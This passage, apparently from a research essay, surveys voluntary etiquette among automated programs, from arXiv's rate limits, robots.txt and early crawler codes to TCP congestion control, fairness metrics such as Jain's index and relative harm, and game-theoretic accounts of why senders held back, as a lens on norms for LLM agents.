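# What voluntary machine-to-machine etiquette on the internet teaches about norms among AI agents

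## Background: rules that programs can break and still work

Since the web's first years, people who run websites have asked the owners of programs that read them to limit those programs' use of the sites. An early case is arXiv, a free online archive of scientific papers. A short program can follow every link on the site and fetch pages as fast as the server will send them. *Robots Beware* (1994), a notice first posted that March, explains that arXiv's server capacity is limited and that human readers have priority. It forbids indiscriminate automated downloads, directs programmers to separate interfaces for machines, and attributes many of the site's overloads to "well-intentioned but thoughtless novices". arXiv's staff also ask that programs querying the search interface wait three seconds between requests. A program that skips the wait still gets its papers, and gets them sooner, as long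 as arXiv keeps responding.

A rule like this is etiquette because it protects others and a program can break it while still working for its owner. Whoever skips the wait benefits, at the expense of the archive and its other readers. A rule can be etiquette even if most programs break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of a social circle whose convention is to send thank-you notes after a dinner party, although few people still send them. How well programs follow their own etiquette therefore has to be measured.

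### Protocols, conventions and enforced rules

Etiquette is easy to confuse with a technical protocol, because both come as instructions to programmers, often in the same document. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which two computers use to exchange a reliable stream of data, contains examples of each. Its checksum requirement is a protocol rule. Before sending a piece of data, the sender adds up its contents in 16-bit chunks and puts a number derived from the total, the checksum, in the header. The receiver repeats the sum and, if the result is wrong, treats the data as damaged and throws it away. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, makes the checksum "never optional" for either side. A program that sends wrong checksums gets nothing delivered, so nobody needs to watch it or complain to its owner.

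TCP also requires senders to slow down when the network ahead of them fills up, which engineers call congestion control. Eddy confirms the requirement but leaves the details to other documents, since many of the available options "do not impact basic interoperability". A sender that never slows down can still exchange data with another computer, even though it disregards the other traffic on the link.

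The word "must" therefore doesn't show which kind of rule a standard is stating. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, sets out when they may use the word in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997). They may use it where programs need the rule in order to work together, or where the rule limits behaviour that could do harm, such as resending the same data too often. The checksum rule meets the first condition and the rule about slowing down meets the second. Both appear in the standards in the same capital letters, but a program can break only the rule about slowing down and still work.

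*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) describes a simulation in which three TCP flows, which slow down when data goes missing, share a link with one flow that does not. (A flow is one stream of data between two computers.) The unresponsive flow must also pass through a much narrower link further on, so it can never deliver more than about 8.4 per cent of what the shared link can carry. When it sends at 8.8 per cent of the shared link's capacity, the other three together get 87.1 per cent. When it sends at 131.5 per cent, the other three together get only 2.4 per cent, but it still delivers its 8.4 per cent, so its owner would notice nothing wrong. The simulation was designed to show an extreme case, and the unresponsive sender gains nothing by sending faster. Floyd also warns that a vendor could profit by making its software more aggressive and advertising a "faster TCP", which could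 push its competitors into doing the same.

The third test is a crawler (a program that fetches web pages by following links) that ignores the delay a site has requested. Duke University Libraries call it "courteous" to leave at least ten seconds between requests. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, asks for fewer than four requests per second, which is up to forty times as fast. The right number depends on what the server can handle and what its owner will tolerate, so no technical fact settles it. A crawler that ignores the requested delay simply finishes earlier.

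A program that makes requests too quickly can end up unable to get the pages it wants. In *Robots in the Web* (1995), Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran one of the early web servers, describes a robot (the usual word then for a crawler) whose rapid requests crashed the server after 170 retrievals. The robot could get no more pages from it. But the crash happened because the machine was weak, not because of the rules of the exchange, and a robot that wanted only 160 pages would have retrieved them all.

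Etiquette also differs from a coordination convention, such as driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the best-known account of such conventions, by the philosopher David Lewis, with two people who want to have dinner together and can choose between two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same place and 0 if they don't. Once both expect to meet at one restaurant, neither has any reason to go to the other. Lewis's conventions are a special case of a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

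An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In the encyclopedia's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose the players own two crawlers that visit the same small server, and cooperating means crawling slowly. Etiquette is hardest to keep up with payoffs like these, because an owner who speeds up alone moves from 2 to 3, so it is not an equilibrium for both to go slowly. It is an equilibrium for both to go fast, since an owner who slows down alone still gets 0.

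The line between conventions and rules that need goodwill is less clear than the two games suggest. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other repeatedly may settle on answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and that this is also a convention. Whether a rule for programs needs goodwill therefore depends on the payoffs and on how often the same parties meet. People still dispute what the payoffs were for some of the internet's oldest rules.

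A rule is enforced when somebody stops or punishes those who break it. arXiv's notice is partly enforced, because its staff monitor traffic, block sites that violate the guidelines, and treat continued rapid requests after a refusal as an attack. In 2026 they moved further toward enforcement. In May, Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, told users that very high use was straining arXiv's servers and that the staff would probably introduce keys, which identify whoever is calling the interface. Three weeks later, Maltzan (2026), in *Rate limit issue*, reported new limits on the traffic behind a recent slowdown. The same request to slow down can be an enforced rule for programs the owner can identify while remaining etiquette for the rest.

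### Who owes what to whom

Four parties have a stake in such a rule: the program, its operator, the person it serves, and the resource owner. The operator is the company or person who runs the program and answers for it. The Wikimedia Foundation (2024), which runs Wikipedia, defines an operator in its policy as anyone who deploys software that calls the Foundation's interfaces. The resource owner runs the website, server, link or interface that the program uses. The operator and the person served are often the same, as when a researcher writes a script for their own project, but they differ when a company runs a program for thousands of customers.

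The norm binds the operator, who follows it through the program. A program can't make promises or amends, and it pauses between requests because somebody set it to. In February 2026, Sethupathi (2026) asked for help on arXiv's discussion list with a "literature review agent" that searched arXiv, with each client waiting three to four seconds between requests. When several reviews ran at once, arXiv's server began to refuse them with the error code for too many requests. Each client kept to its pause, but together they sent more than one request every three seconds. Only an operator can keep the combined rate down, by counting requests across everything it runs.

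A refusal does not prove that a program broke the etiquette, though. Later in the same discussion, other users reported refusals even after waiting five minutes between requests. In June, arXiv's staff traced these refusals to a newer, system-wide limit of their own and fixed it.

### Koster's guidelines and Eichmann's ethic

People were arguing about the duties of automated programs when the web had only a handful of them. Koster (1993) wrote the first general code of conduct, *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, in response to a few robots visiting his server. He starts by asking whether the world needs another robot. Those who go ahead should name the robot, put their own e-mail address in its requests, announce it in a public newsgroup beforehand, and test it on their own machines first.

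Much of the advice concerns the writer's own conduct. Writers should stay logged in while the robot runs, so that people can reach them, and should suspend it when they go away for a few days. They should keep logs and be able to stop the robot or make it skip a site. If someone objects to its visits, they should keep it away and not lecture that person on why the project is worthwhile. They should not get round a barrier just to prove that it can be done, which someone had done to Koster and which annoyed him. Since a robot uses other people's machines, its owner should publish what it collects.

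The guidelines recommend retrieving one document per minute rather than one per second, and preferably one every five minutes, because "what's the rush, it's only a program". They add that even a full run every two months is probably too often. These figures reflect the small servers of the time and are much stricter than the four requests per second that Read the Docs now tolerates.

The guidelines carried no penalties. Koster listed a few badly behaved robots as examples, considered making a league table, and noted that one offender had "since improved". In February 1994, he proposed robots.txt, a file in which a website says which programs may fetch which pages, in *Important*, a message to the web's main developers' list (Koster, 1994). He assumed that robots "will never go away". Because the proposal required no change to any server, browser or protocol, it was equally easy to adopt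 and to ignore.

Later that year David Eichmann, a computer scientist in Houston who ran his own crawler, tried to turn this practice into an ethic. His paper *Ethical Web Agents* uses "Web agents" for programs that act autonomously on some task, and assumes that nobody can reasonably prevent their spread. It gives partly different duties to service agents, which gather information to build something for public use, such as a search index, and user agents, which deal with servers directly on behalf of one person.

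| Duty | What it asks | Service agent | User agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Others can trace the activity to the operator or user | Yes | Yes |
| Moderation | Pace and frequency suit the server and the network | Yes | Yes |
| Openness | The results are open to a community as wide as the agent's reach | Yes | No |
| Respect | The agent keeps to the limits that server operators set | Yes | No |
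| Authority | The service is accurate and up to date | Yes | No |
| Appropriateness | The right questions go to the right servers | No | Yes |
| Vigilance | The user's requests have no unforeseen consequences | No | Yes |

Under Eichmann's list, a user agent should send requests to a server at a moderate pace, but the list includes no rule that it stay out of areas a site owner has closed to robots. The item on appropriateness narrows this gap somewhat, because Eichmann expects user agents to rely on search services for anything that would require roaming the whole web.

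Koster recognized the distinction and was much more critical of programs that serve one person. He argued in 1995 that a community may accept a robot whose results it can use, but that one working for a single user gives nothing back. He worried more about how many people would run such robots. Once ordinary users have one, some will misuse it "through ignorance or arrogance", and its author can no longer correct the copies already in circulation. Koster thought that nobody should distribute these robots to end users, and he reported that some authors had agreed to cancel their releases.

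Both men thought the voluntary approach was working. Eichmann described an emerging consensus, which he credited partly to peer pressure. Koster wrote that most robot writers already followed the guidelines and that incidents had become fewer. Neither gave counts to support this, and Koster was judging his own rules, in the same article that describes the crashed server. The community was also very small, since Eichmann knew of only "twenty-odd" documented crawlers.

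### The question for LLM agents

The old question now arises with agents built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it receives. In an LLM agent, a surrounding program gives the model a goal and some tools, such as one that fetches web pages. The model writes out which tool to use, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished.

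A conventional crawler waits because its author wrote a pause into its code. The operator of an LLM agent can also write a pause into the program that runs the model. But the model picks many of the steps as it goes, so whether the agent holds back may also depend on its training, its instructions, and what it reads. Its operator may not know which sites it will visit. Many of these agents are what Eichmann calls user agents, and anyone can start one.

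What would sustain etiquette among LLM agents that share websites, interfaces and other limited resources depends on why older programs followed their rules, where they did. If they did so because of peer pressure among the developers of some twenty crawlers, who read the same mailing lists, there is little reason to expect the same from millions of strangers. If there was never much to gain by breaking the rules, the number of strangers matters less than whether there is much to gain now.

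## Congestion control: how senders share a link, and what a fair share is

The rule that TCP senders slow down when a link is full goes back to a series of breakdowns that began in October 1986. That month, throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) traced such failures largely to the way computers retransmitted data that seemed lost.

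Computers on the internet send data in packets, small blocks that travel separately. When packets reach a router (the machine at each junction) faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue and discards new arrivals once the queue is full. A TCP receiver acknowledges the packets that reach it, and the sender resends any packet that isn't acknowledged in time.

In 1986 many senders resent packets too soon. As queues grew, acknowledgements came back late, so senders resent packets that were still on their way, and the copies made the queues longer. The TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time, which is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Jacobson calculated that this was long enough only when the network ran below about 30 per cent of its capacity. At 75 per cent, the load on the Arpanet during a later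 collapse, round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen.

Floyd defines congestion collapse as a state in which more load on a network reduces the useful work it does. It does not clear up by itself, because needless copies of packets keep the queues full. In a revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) reported that routers by then commonly dropped 10 per cent of incoming packets. They blamed much of this on how programmers had implemented the protocols rather than on the protocols themselves.

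### Adding slowly and halving quickly

Jacobson's remedy included a better estimate of how long to wait, but it was based mainly on a principle he called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, its sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Each acknowledgement shows that a packet has left, so the sender can use acknowledgements to time new packets. The sender also adjusts how many packets may be under way at once, a number engineers call the congestion window.

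1. It starts with a window of one packet and adds one for every acknowledgement, so the window doubles with each round trip. This phase has the misleading name "slow start".
2. When a packet goes missing, the sender notes half its current window as a threshold, drops back to one packet and starts again.
3. Once the window reaches the threshold, the sender adds only one packet per round trip, until the next loss.

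Reno, the later version that became the IETF's standard, usually continues from the halved window instead of going back to one packet. Engineers call this pattern additive increase and multiplicative decrease, because the sender increases its window by adding a constant and reduces it by multiplying by a fraction.

Jacobson could treat a missing packet as a sign of congestion because damage in transit caused very few losses on most paths. Using loss as the signal also meant that nobody had to change the routers. He made the increase gentle and the cut sharp because a network overloads easily and has difficulty recovering. His reasons for cutting the window by half were rough. When a sender is just starting, half its current window is known to have got through. When it has been running for a while, a loss probably means that a new connection has taken half the link. He gave less justification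 for the increase of one packet, which he thought was "almost certainly too large".

He tested the rules with four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second, under conditions chosen to cause congestion. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and unneeded copies took up about a quarter of the link's capacity. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and one got 0.5. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link. Two transfers still got 8 kilobytes per second while the other two got 4.5, because the receivers in the slower two ran older software that acknowledged packets in large batches.

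Jacobson wrote that senders can keep a network from overloading, but only the routers, where flows meet, have enough information to divide its capacity fairly. Under simple conditions, though, additive increase and multiplicative decrease move unequal senders toward equal shares. Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 100 units, and one starts at 70 and the other at 10.

| Step | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Gap |
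|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Both add 10 and fill the link | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Both lose packets and halve | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Both add 25 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 | 15 |
| Both add 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 100 | 15 |

If sender A starts at 70 and sender B at 10, equal increases leave the gap of 60 unchanged and each joint halving cuts it in half, so after four halvings it is 3.75. Other combinations would not even out the shares. If both senders grew by 25 per cent, they would reach 87.5 and 12.5, and halving would bring them to 43.75 and 6.25. Sender A would always have seven times as much as sender B. If both increased by equal amounts and also subtracted equal amounts after a loss, the gap would stay at 60.

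The example assumes that both senders lose packets at the same moments and have the same round-trip time. A Reno flow with a 20-millisecond round trip adds a packet five times as often as one with a 100-millisecond round trip, so it ends up with more of the link. The example also assumes that both senders follow the rule. If A ignores losses, B loses its share to A by following the rule. A stays at 80 when B falls from 20 to 10, and both then add 5, which takes A to 85 and B to 15. The next round takes A to almost 89.

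### The TCP-friendly rate

The rules for growing and cutting back determine how fast a Reno flow can go at a given rate of loss. Suppose it loses one packet each time its window reaches W packets. The window falls to W/2 and needs W/2 round trips to grow back, and over that time it averages 3W/4. The flow therefore sends about 3W²/8 packets for every one it loses, which makes the loss rate p equal to 8/(3W²). Solving for W and converting the average window into a speed gives:

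throughput ≈ 1.22 × MSS / (RTT × √p)

MSS is the largest amount of data a packet may hold, and RTT is the round-trip time. With 1,500 bytes of data per packet, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives a speed of about 1.5 megabits per second. Doubling the round-trip time halves the speed, as does quadrupling the loss rate. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula without the constant.

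A flow is "TCP-friendly" if it sends no faster than this formula allows. The rule suits applications such as video streaming, which work badly if their speed keeps halving. It lets them change speed gradually while using no more bandwidth on average than a TCP flow would in their place. In the 2000 guidance, Floyd set a similar limit for a "TCP-compatible" flow, which slows down during congestion and, over time, uses no more bandwidth than standard TCP would under the same conditions. Floyd regarded any more aggressive flow as a significant threat to the internet's performance.

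A flow's average rate does not show when it takes its share. Bob Briscoe pointed out in his 2007 polemic *Flow Rate Fairness* that a smooth flow with the same average rate as TCP takes more than TCP when the link is congested and less when it is not. The smooth flow therefore causes more congestion, and taking less in quiet periods does not make up for that.

Ware and colleagues objected for a different reason, that the rule ties every new algorithm to Reno's weaknesses, which are severe on fast, long links. To average 10 gigabits per second over a path with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, Reno needs a window of about 83,000 packets of 1,500 bytes each. Because it adds only one packet per round trip, it takes about an hour and a half to recover from a single loss. A sender that keeps to the TCP-friendly rate on such a link leaves most of the capacity idle, even when no other sender wants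 it, unless losses are extremely rare.

### CUBIC and BBR

CUBIC was an answer to this waste. After a loss it cuts the window to 70 per cent, where Reno cuts it to 50. It then grows along a cubic curve:

W(t) = C × (t − K)³ + Wmax

Here t is the time since growth resumed, Wmax is the window just before the loss, K is the time the curve takes to return to Wmax, and C is a constant that sets how fast the window grows. The window grows quickly at first, levels off near Wmax, and speeds up again if no new loss follows. Because growth depends on elapsed time rather than the number of round trips, distant computers are at less of a disadvantage than under Reno.

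The smaller cut makes the senders' shares converge more slowly. If the two senders in the worked example cut to 70 per cent and still grew by equal amounts, the gap of 60 would be 14.4 after four losses, not 3.75. Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the standard published in 2023, accept this in exchange for better use of fast links. They also have CUBIC estimate the window that Reno would have and use that whenever it is larger than CUBIC's own. This makes the two behave alike on short or slow paths, where Reno works well. But the rule only guarantees that CUBIC gets at least as much as Reno, and doesn't stop CUBIC from getting more.

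BBR ("bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time"), which Google added to Linux in 2016, has senders watch different signals. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) describes the current version, BBRv3, which measures how fast the network has recently delivered the sender's data and the shortest round trip of the past ten seconds. Multiplying the two gives the amount of data the path can hold without a queue. At 100 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds, that is half a megabyte. BBR tries to keep about that much data in transit, sends at the measured delivery rate, and occasionally sends faster to check whether more capacity has become free.

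Cardwell and colleagues argue that loss has become a poor guide to congestion. Where routers have short queues, a brief burst can cause losses on a link that is mostly idle, and Reno and CUBIC then slow down unnecessarily. Where queues are long, both keep sending faster until the queue is full, which delays everyone's traffic. To hold 10 gigabits per second over a 100-millisecond path, CUBIC needs more than 40 seconds between losses, which is hard to achieve, though far easier than the hour and a half Reno needs. With a loss rate of 1 per cent on the same path, CUBIC cannot exceed 3 megabits per second, whatever the link's capacity.

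BBRv3 tolerates losses of up to 2 per cent per round trip while it probes for more bandwidth. This helps explain why BBR and CUBIC can share a link unevenly, because loss that BBR tolerates is enough to push a CUBIC flow on a long path down to a small fraction of the link. BBRv3 does respond to loss, much more than the first version of BBR did, and it is designed to leave some room for other traffic.

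### What the IETF asks of a new algorithm

Floyd's *Congestion Control Principles* (RFC 2914, 2000) gave the standards process the task of preventing an "arms race" between protocols, much like the one Floyd feared among vendors. It cited the IETF's criteria for protocols that send to many receivers at once as a model. Those criteria placed "a great burden of proof" on any design more aggressive than TCP.

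*Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, RFC 9743, March 2025), the current guidance, requires the IETF to consider how a proposed algorithm competes with the standard ones, including Reno and CUBIC, and whether it could do more harm than they do. Harm here includes added delay and packet loss as well as lost capacity. Evaluators must also assess whether the algorithm could starve other flows, and make sure that it backs off if all feedback stops. In extreme congestion, the algorithm should either stop sending or slow to one packet per round trip and then keep increasing the gap between packets. The abstract of any resulting standard must state whether the IETF agrees that the algorithm is safe for use on the internet.

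Duke and Fairhurst mostly set no numerical limits, and they say a new algorithm need not be strictly friendly to Reno or CUBIC. They leave the people taking part to judge how much harm is too much. They also concede that developers do not wait for approval. Linux adopted CUBIC as its default after a 2008 research paper. The IETF first published a description in 2017 and made it a standard in 2023, by which time Windows and Apple's systems used it too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this did not follow the IETF's procedure, and their standard loosened an older limit on aggressiveness so that CUBIC would comply.

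BBR is following the same path. In March 2026, Swett told the responsible working group that the editors were aiming for an experimental document (*BBR Congestion Control Draft*, 2026). Their proposed requirements for publication include several large deployments, fair sharing among BBR flows, and coexistence with Reno and CUBIC. Under the 2025 guidance, nobody should make an experimental algorithm the default, yet Google had already moved all its sites to BBRv3. The IETF can withhold its endorsement and publicize evidence of harm, but it cannot keep an algorithm off the internet.

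### Two definitions of fairness

Network engineers have long used two definitions of a fair share. An allocation is max-min fair if no sender's share can grow without shrinking the share of a sender that has the same or less. Engineers find this allocation by dividing the link equally, giving any sender that can use less than its share only what it can use, and dividing the remainder equally among the others until nothing is left. If three senders can use 10, 30 and 80 units of a 100-unit link, an equal share is 33.3 units. The first sender gets 10, which leaves 45 for each of the others. The second gets 30, and the third gets the remaining 60. These unequal shares are max-min fair because the third sender gets only what the other two can't use.

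Jain's index turns the evenness of an allocation into a number. For n shares x₁ to xₙ it is:

J = (Σx)² / (n × Σx²)

The index is 1 when all shares are equal and falls to 1/n when one of n parties has everything. If half the parties share the link equally and the others get nothing, it is 0.5.

Both definitions depend on what counts as a party. Suppose one user opens nine connections over a link of 100 units, another user opens one, and all ten connections follow the same algorithm and get 10 units each. If each connection is a party, the shares sum to 100 and their squares sum to 1,000, so the index is 100² / (10 × 1,000), or 1, and the allocation is also max-min fair. If each user is a party, the shares are 90 and 10, and the index is 100² / (2 × 8,200), or about 0.61, even though every connection followed the algorithm. A max-min fair division would give each user 50 if both wanted the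 whole link.

Floyd knew of the problem, since some web browsers already opened several connections to the same site to go faster. The web standard at the time advised that a program serving one user should keep no more than two connections to any server. Floyd quoted a guess that the best unit was often the pair of computers exchanging data, but called the choice partly a question of policy. The arXiv client described earlier had the same problem, since each copy kept within the limit, but together they exceeded it.

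### Briscoe's case against equal flow rates

Briscoe, then at the telecommunications company BT, thought this proved that the idea itself was wrong. He argued that people owe fairness to other people and to organisations, and that a flow is only a transfer of data between two programs. He compared equal flow rates to food rations that count as fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets.

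Anyone can create more flows, alone or in a group. In Briscoe's example, three pairs of computers relay parts of one another's traffic, turning their three flows into nine. If a fourth pair uses the same link with a single flow, it gets a tenth of the capacity, while each colluding pair gets three tenths. Treating each pair of network addresses as one party does not solve this, because hundreds of users may share an address and a sender can forge one.

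Equal rates also don't account for how long each program uses the link. Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where helpers divide each loaf of bread equally among the people queueing at that moment. One person joins every queue, and the others come only once. Nobody can judge whether the arrangement is fair without knowing who has eaten before. Similarly, a program that downloads all day and one that runs for a minute may have equal rates whenever both are active, though the first receives far more data.

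Briscoe also argues that flow rate is the wrong thing to share. It is a bad measure of benefit, since a bit in a text message may be worth ten orders of magnitude more than a bit in a video. It is also a bad measure of the burden on other users, because extra traffic on an idle link takes nothing from them. Briscoe proposed to count congestion volume instead, which is a flow's rate multiplied by the level of congestion and added up over time. If two users send at 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a link that carries 450, the excess is 50 out of 500, or 10 per cent. After half a second, one user has caused 10 kilobits of congestion and the other 15. In practice, congestion volume is the amount of each user's data that routers have dropped or marked as a warning of congestion, and splitting a transfer into nine flows does not reduce it.

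Briscoe justifies this quantity with a 1997 proof by Frank Kelly. Kelly showed that if users bear the cost of the congestion they cause and weigh it against their own benefit, the total benefit to all users is as large as it can be. The proof depends on assumptions about how users value speed and react to costs. Calling the outcome fair requires a further premise, which Briscoe sums up as "you get what you pay for" and which many people would reject. He allows for this by letting a university or a country divide its allowance among its members however it likes.

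His argument about splitting flows doesn't depend on that economics. Someone who thinks every user deserves an equal share, regardless of payment, has just as much reason to object to the user with nine connections. The practical difficulty is that counting by user requires knowing which flows belong to whom, and Briscoe expected only the provider that connects a customer to the internet to know that.

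### Harm instead of fairness

Ware and colleagues also wanted to stop using equal flow rates to decide whether a new algorithm was fit for use, but their reasons were closer to engineering. Even existing algorithms fail to share equally. Short CUBIC flows, for instance, often finish before they reach their fair share, and developers had defended being unfair to CUBIC by arguing that CUBIC is unfair to itself. Fairness measures also handle delay badly, because delay should be reduced rather than divided. Finally, Jain's index has the same value whichever algorithm loses. It is 0.61 when a new algorithm takes 90 units and leaves an old one 10, and still 0.61 when the shares are reversed, though users of the old algorithm have grounds to complain only in the first case.

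They proposed to measure harm, the share of its solo performance that a flow loses when a competitor arrives. If x is the performance alone and y the performance in competition, then for quantities such as throughput, where more is better:

harm = (x − y) / x

For quantities such as delay, where less is better, harm is (y − x) / y. In the paper's example, Alice is on a video call when her roommate starts a large file transfer. The call's throughput falls from 15 to 10 megabits per second, and its delay rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds. The transfer has caused a throughput harm of 0.33 and a delay harm of 0.2. A flow that never uses more than a tenth of the link suffers no throughput harm when another takes the remaining nine tenths.

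A new algorithm is therefore acceptable to deploy beside an existing one if it harms the existing one's flows no more than they harm each other. Two CUBIC flows that share a link equally each lose half of the throughput they would have alone, a harm of 0.5. If a CUBIC flow would get 100 units alone, a new algorithm that leaves it 60 does a harm of 0.4 and is acceptable, while one that leaves it 10 does a harm of 0.9 and is not. Unlike the TCP-friendly rule, this test does not require new algorithms to copy Reno's behaviour.

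The bar protects the algorithms people already use, including their defects. Ware and colleagues left open how widely used an algorithm must be to deserve protection. This matters because if an aggressive algorithm drives most users away from a gentler one, those who remain could lose their protection as a result. The 2025 guidance adopts the idea of comparing an algorithm's harm with that of existing standards, but it doesn't set a numerical bar.

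### What the 2026 study found

Seven years later, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, used the measure to compare BBR's versions. Raw harm depends on how many flows compete, so for long transfers they subtracted the harm that equal sharing would cause:

relative harm = harm − (1 − a / (a + b))

Here a is the number of flows suffering the harm and b is the number of competitors. Zero means equal shares, and a positive value means the competitors took more. The baseline for long transfers is the equal split that the 2019 paper called too idealistic, so a positive score does not prove that an algorithm fails the 2019 paper's standard. For short transfers, the baseline is the harm that the existing algorithm does to itself, as originally proposed.

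Ware and colleagues ran real implementations over emulated links, and used two search programs to look for the speeds, delays, queue sizes and numbers of flows at which one algorithm harms another most. BBRv3 did much less harm to CUBIC than BBRv1 did. On slow links with short round trips, where BBRv1 did most harm, the predicted harm fell by 81 per cent. In one test, where a single BBR flow competed with five CUBIC flows on a link of 25 megabits per second, harm fell from 0.68 with BBRv1 to 0.09 with BBRv3. They think the improvement came from making BBR respond to losses.

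On fast links with long round trips, harm stayed about the same. The length of the test also mattered a great deal. When one CUBIC flow competed with two BBRv3 flows on a link of 200 megabits per second, it averaged 22.7 megabits per second over three minutes, but only 4.2 once the flows had settled. An equal share would have been about 67. A developer who stopped the test early, or averaged over all of it, would have thought BBRv3 much less harmful than it was.

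Short transfers, which make up most flows on the internet, also did lasting damage. In one of the worst settings, a long CUBIC flow took far longer to recover from four short BBR flows than from four short CUBIC flows. Replacing BBRv1 with BBRv3 made almost no difference in that setting.

The study also covered L4S, a newer system for applications that need very low delay, such as live video. Routers that support L4S keep its traffic in a separate queue and mark packets early to warn of congestion, and an algorithm called Prague responds to the marks. In one of the worst cases found for long flows, three Prague flows got more of the link than three CUBIC flows, with a relative harm of 0.26. Ware and colleagues judged this not much worse than the harm CUBIC flows do to each other. The highest relative harm for BBR was 0.81. Despite the separate queues, a single short CUBIC flow noticeably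 reduced how much a long Prague flow downloaded, and Prague recovered slowly because it still speeds up in small steps, as Reno does.

These are worst cases from a search designed to find them, with at most five flows on each side, so they do not show how often such harm occurs on the internet. BBR's developers removed much of the harm after other researchers had measured it, but Google had already put the first version into wide use.

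Relative harm does not resolve Briscoe's objection, however, because it limits how aggressive each connection may be but not how many connections a user may open. In the earlier example, the user with one connection would get 100 units alone but gets 10 beside the user with nine. The harm is 0.9, which is also the expected harm for one flow against nine, so the relative harm is zero. The 2019 bar has the same problem if it compares nine flows of a new algorithm with nine of the old.

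## Why senders held back: three explanations

For decades, senders followed the congestion control rule to slow down, even though any of them could have ignored it and benefited. This seems to offer encouraging evidence that machines working for self-interested owners can sustain a norm that nobody enforces.

Park's Purdue University course slides, *Congestion Control*, present the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between the two crawlers. Two senders get 5 megabits per second each if both hold back and 3 each if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. Decades of restraint would be surprising with these payoffs.

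There are three main explanations. Most senders may have just run the algorithm that came with their operating system. Cheating may have benefited senders less than the game suggests. Or networks may now separate their customers' traffic so well, and have so much spare capacity, that restraint makes little difference.

### What a cheat stood to gain

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) asked what would happen if every sender tried to get as much data through as it could. In their "TCP Game", each flow sets how many packets to add per round trip and how far to cut back after a loss. Its payoff is the amount of data it delivers, not counting repeats. They used analysis and simulation to find the game's Nash equilibria, then examined how well the network would run at those equilibria.

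The answer depended on how TCP recovers from losses. When senders used Reno and routers discarded packets only when their queues were full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. Reno copes badly with several losses at once and often has to stop and wait for a timer, so a sender that sends too aggressively slows itself down. A later option, selective acknowledgement (SACK), lets the receiver list exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender can fill the gaps without stopping. When senders used SACK, the equilibria were very inefficient. Akella and colleagues concluded that the earlier internet could have survived selfish senders but that the internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them. They also found that a simple change to routers would fix most of the problem.

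Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, spell out what the equilibrium with SACK involves. If the cut after a loss is fixed, each sender wants to raise its increase without limit. If the increase is fixed, each wants to stop cutting back altogether. Everyone would in effect switch congestion control off, and the network would probably collapse. The reason lies in the formula for what one sender delivers:

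goodput = c × α / (A + α)

Here c is the capacity of the link, α is the number of packets the sender adds per round trip, and A is the sum of the other senders' increases. If 100 senders share a link of 100 megabits per second and each adds one packet per round trip, each gets 1 megabit per second. If one sender adds 2 while the rest still add one, it gets 1.98 megabits per second, and if it adds 11, it gets 10. However large α already is, raising it further increases the sender's share.

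Yet SACK was spreading by 2004 and no collapse had followed. Christin and colleagues thought the prediction failed because a Nash equilibrium assumes that people take every available gain, however small. They proposed a looser condition, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some amount ε by changing its behaviour. Suppose n senders all add the standard one packet per round trip, and none can raise that by more than K packets. The most that any of them can gain is then less than:

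c × K / n

In the example with 100 senders, a sender that adds a second packet per round trip gains less than 1 megabit per second. If changing the software is more trouble than that gain is worth, everyone keeps the standard setting.

However, the gain is small only compared with the whole link. The sender that goes from 1 to 1.98 megabits per second finishes its transfers in about half the time. The argument also depends heavily on the limit K. Christin and colleagues justify it by assuming that a user who can't see the state of the whole network will try small changes one at a time, but ten such steps would take the sender from 1 megabit per second to 10. And a company with thousands of servers needs to develop the change only once to benefit on every flow. The argument therefore explains fairly well why people at home did not rewrite their TCP software, but it is much less convincing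 about large companies.

### Defaults: one decision for many senders

Akella and colleagues suggested that users might find it technically difficult to make their machines greedy. But for most of the web, the server sends nearly all the data when someone reads a page or watches a video, so the website's operator or its hosting company chooses the congestion control algorithm, not the user. An operator who doesn't choose one gets the operating system's default, which on Linux is CUBIC.

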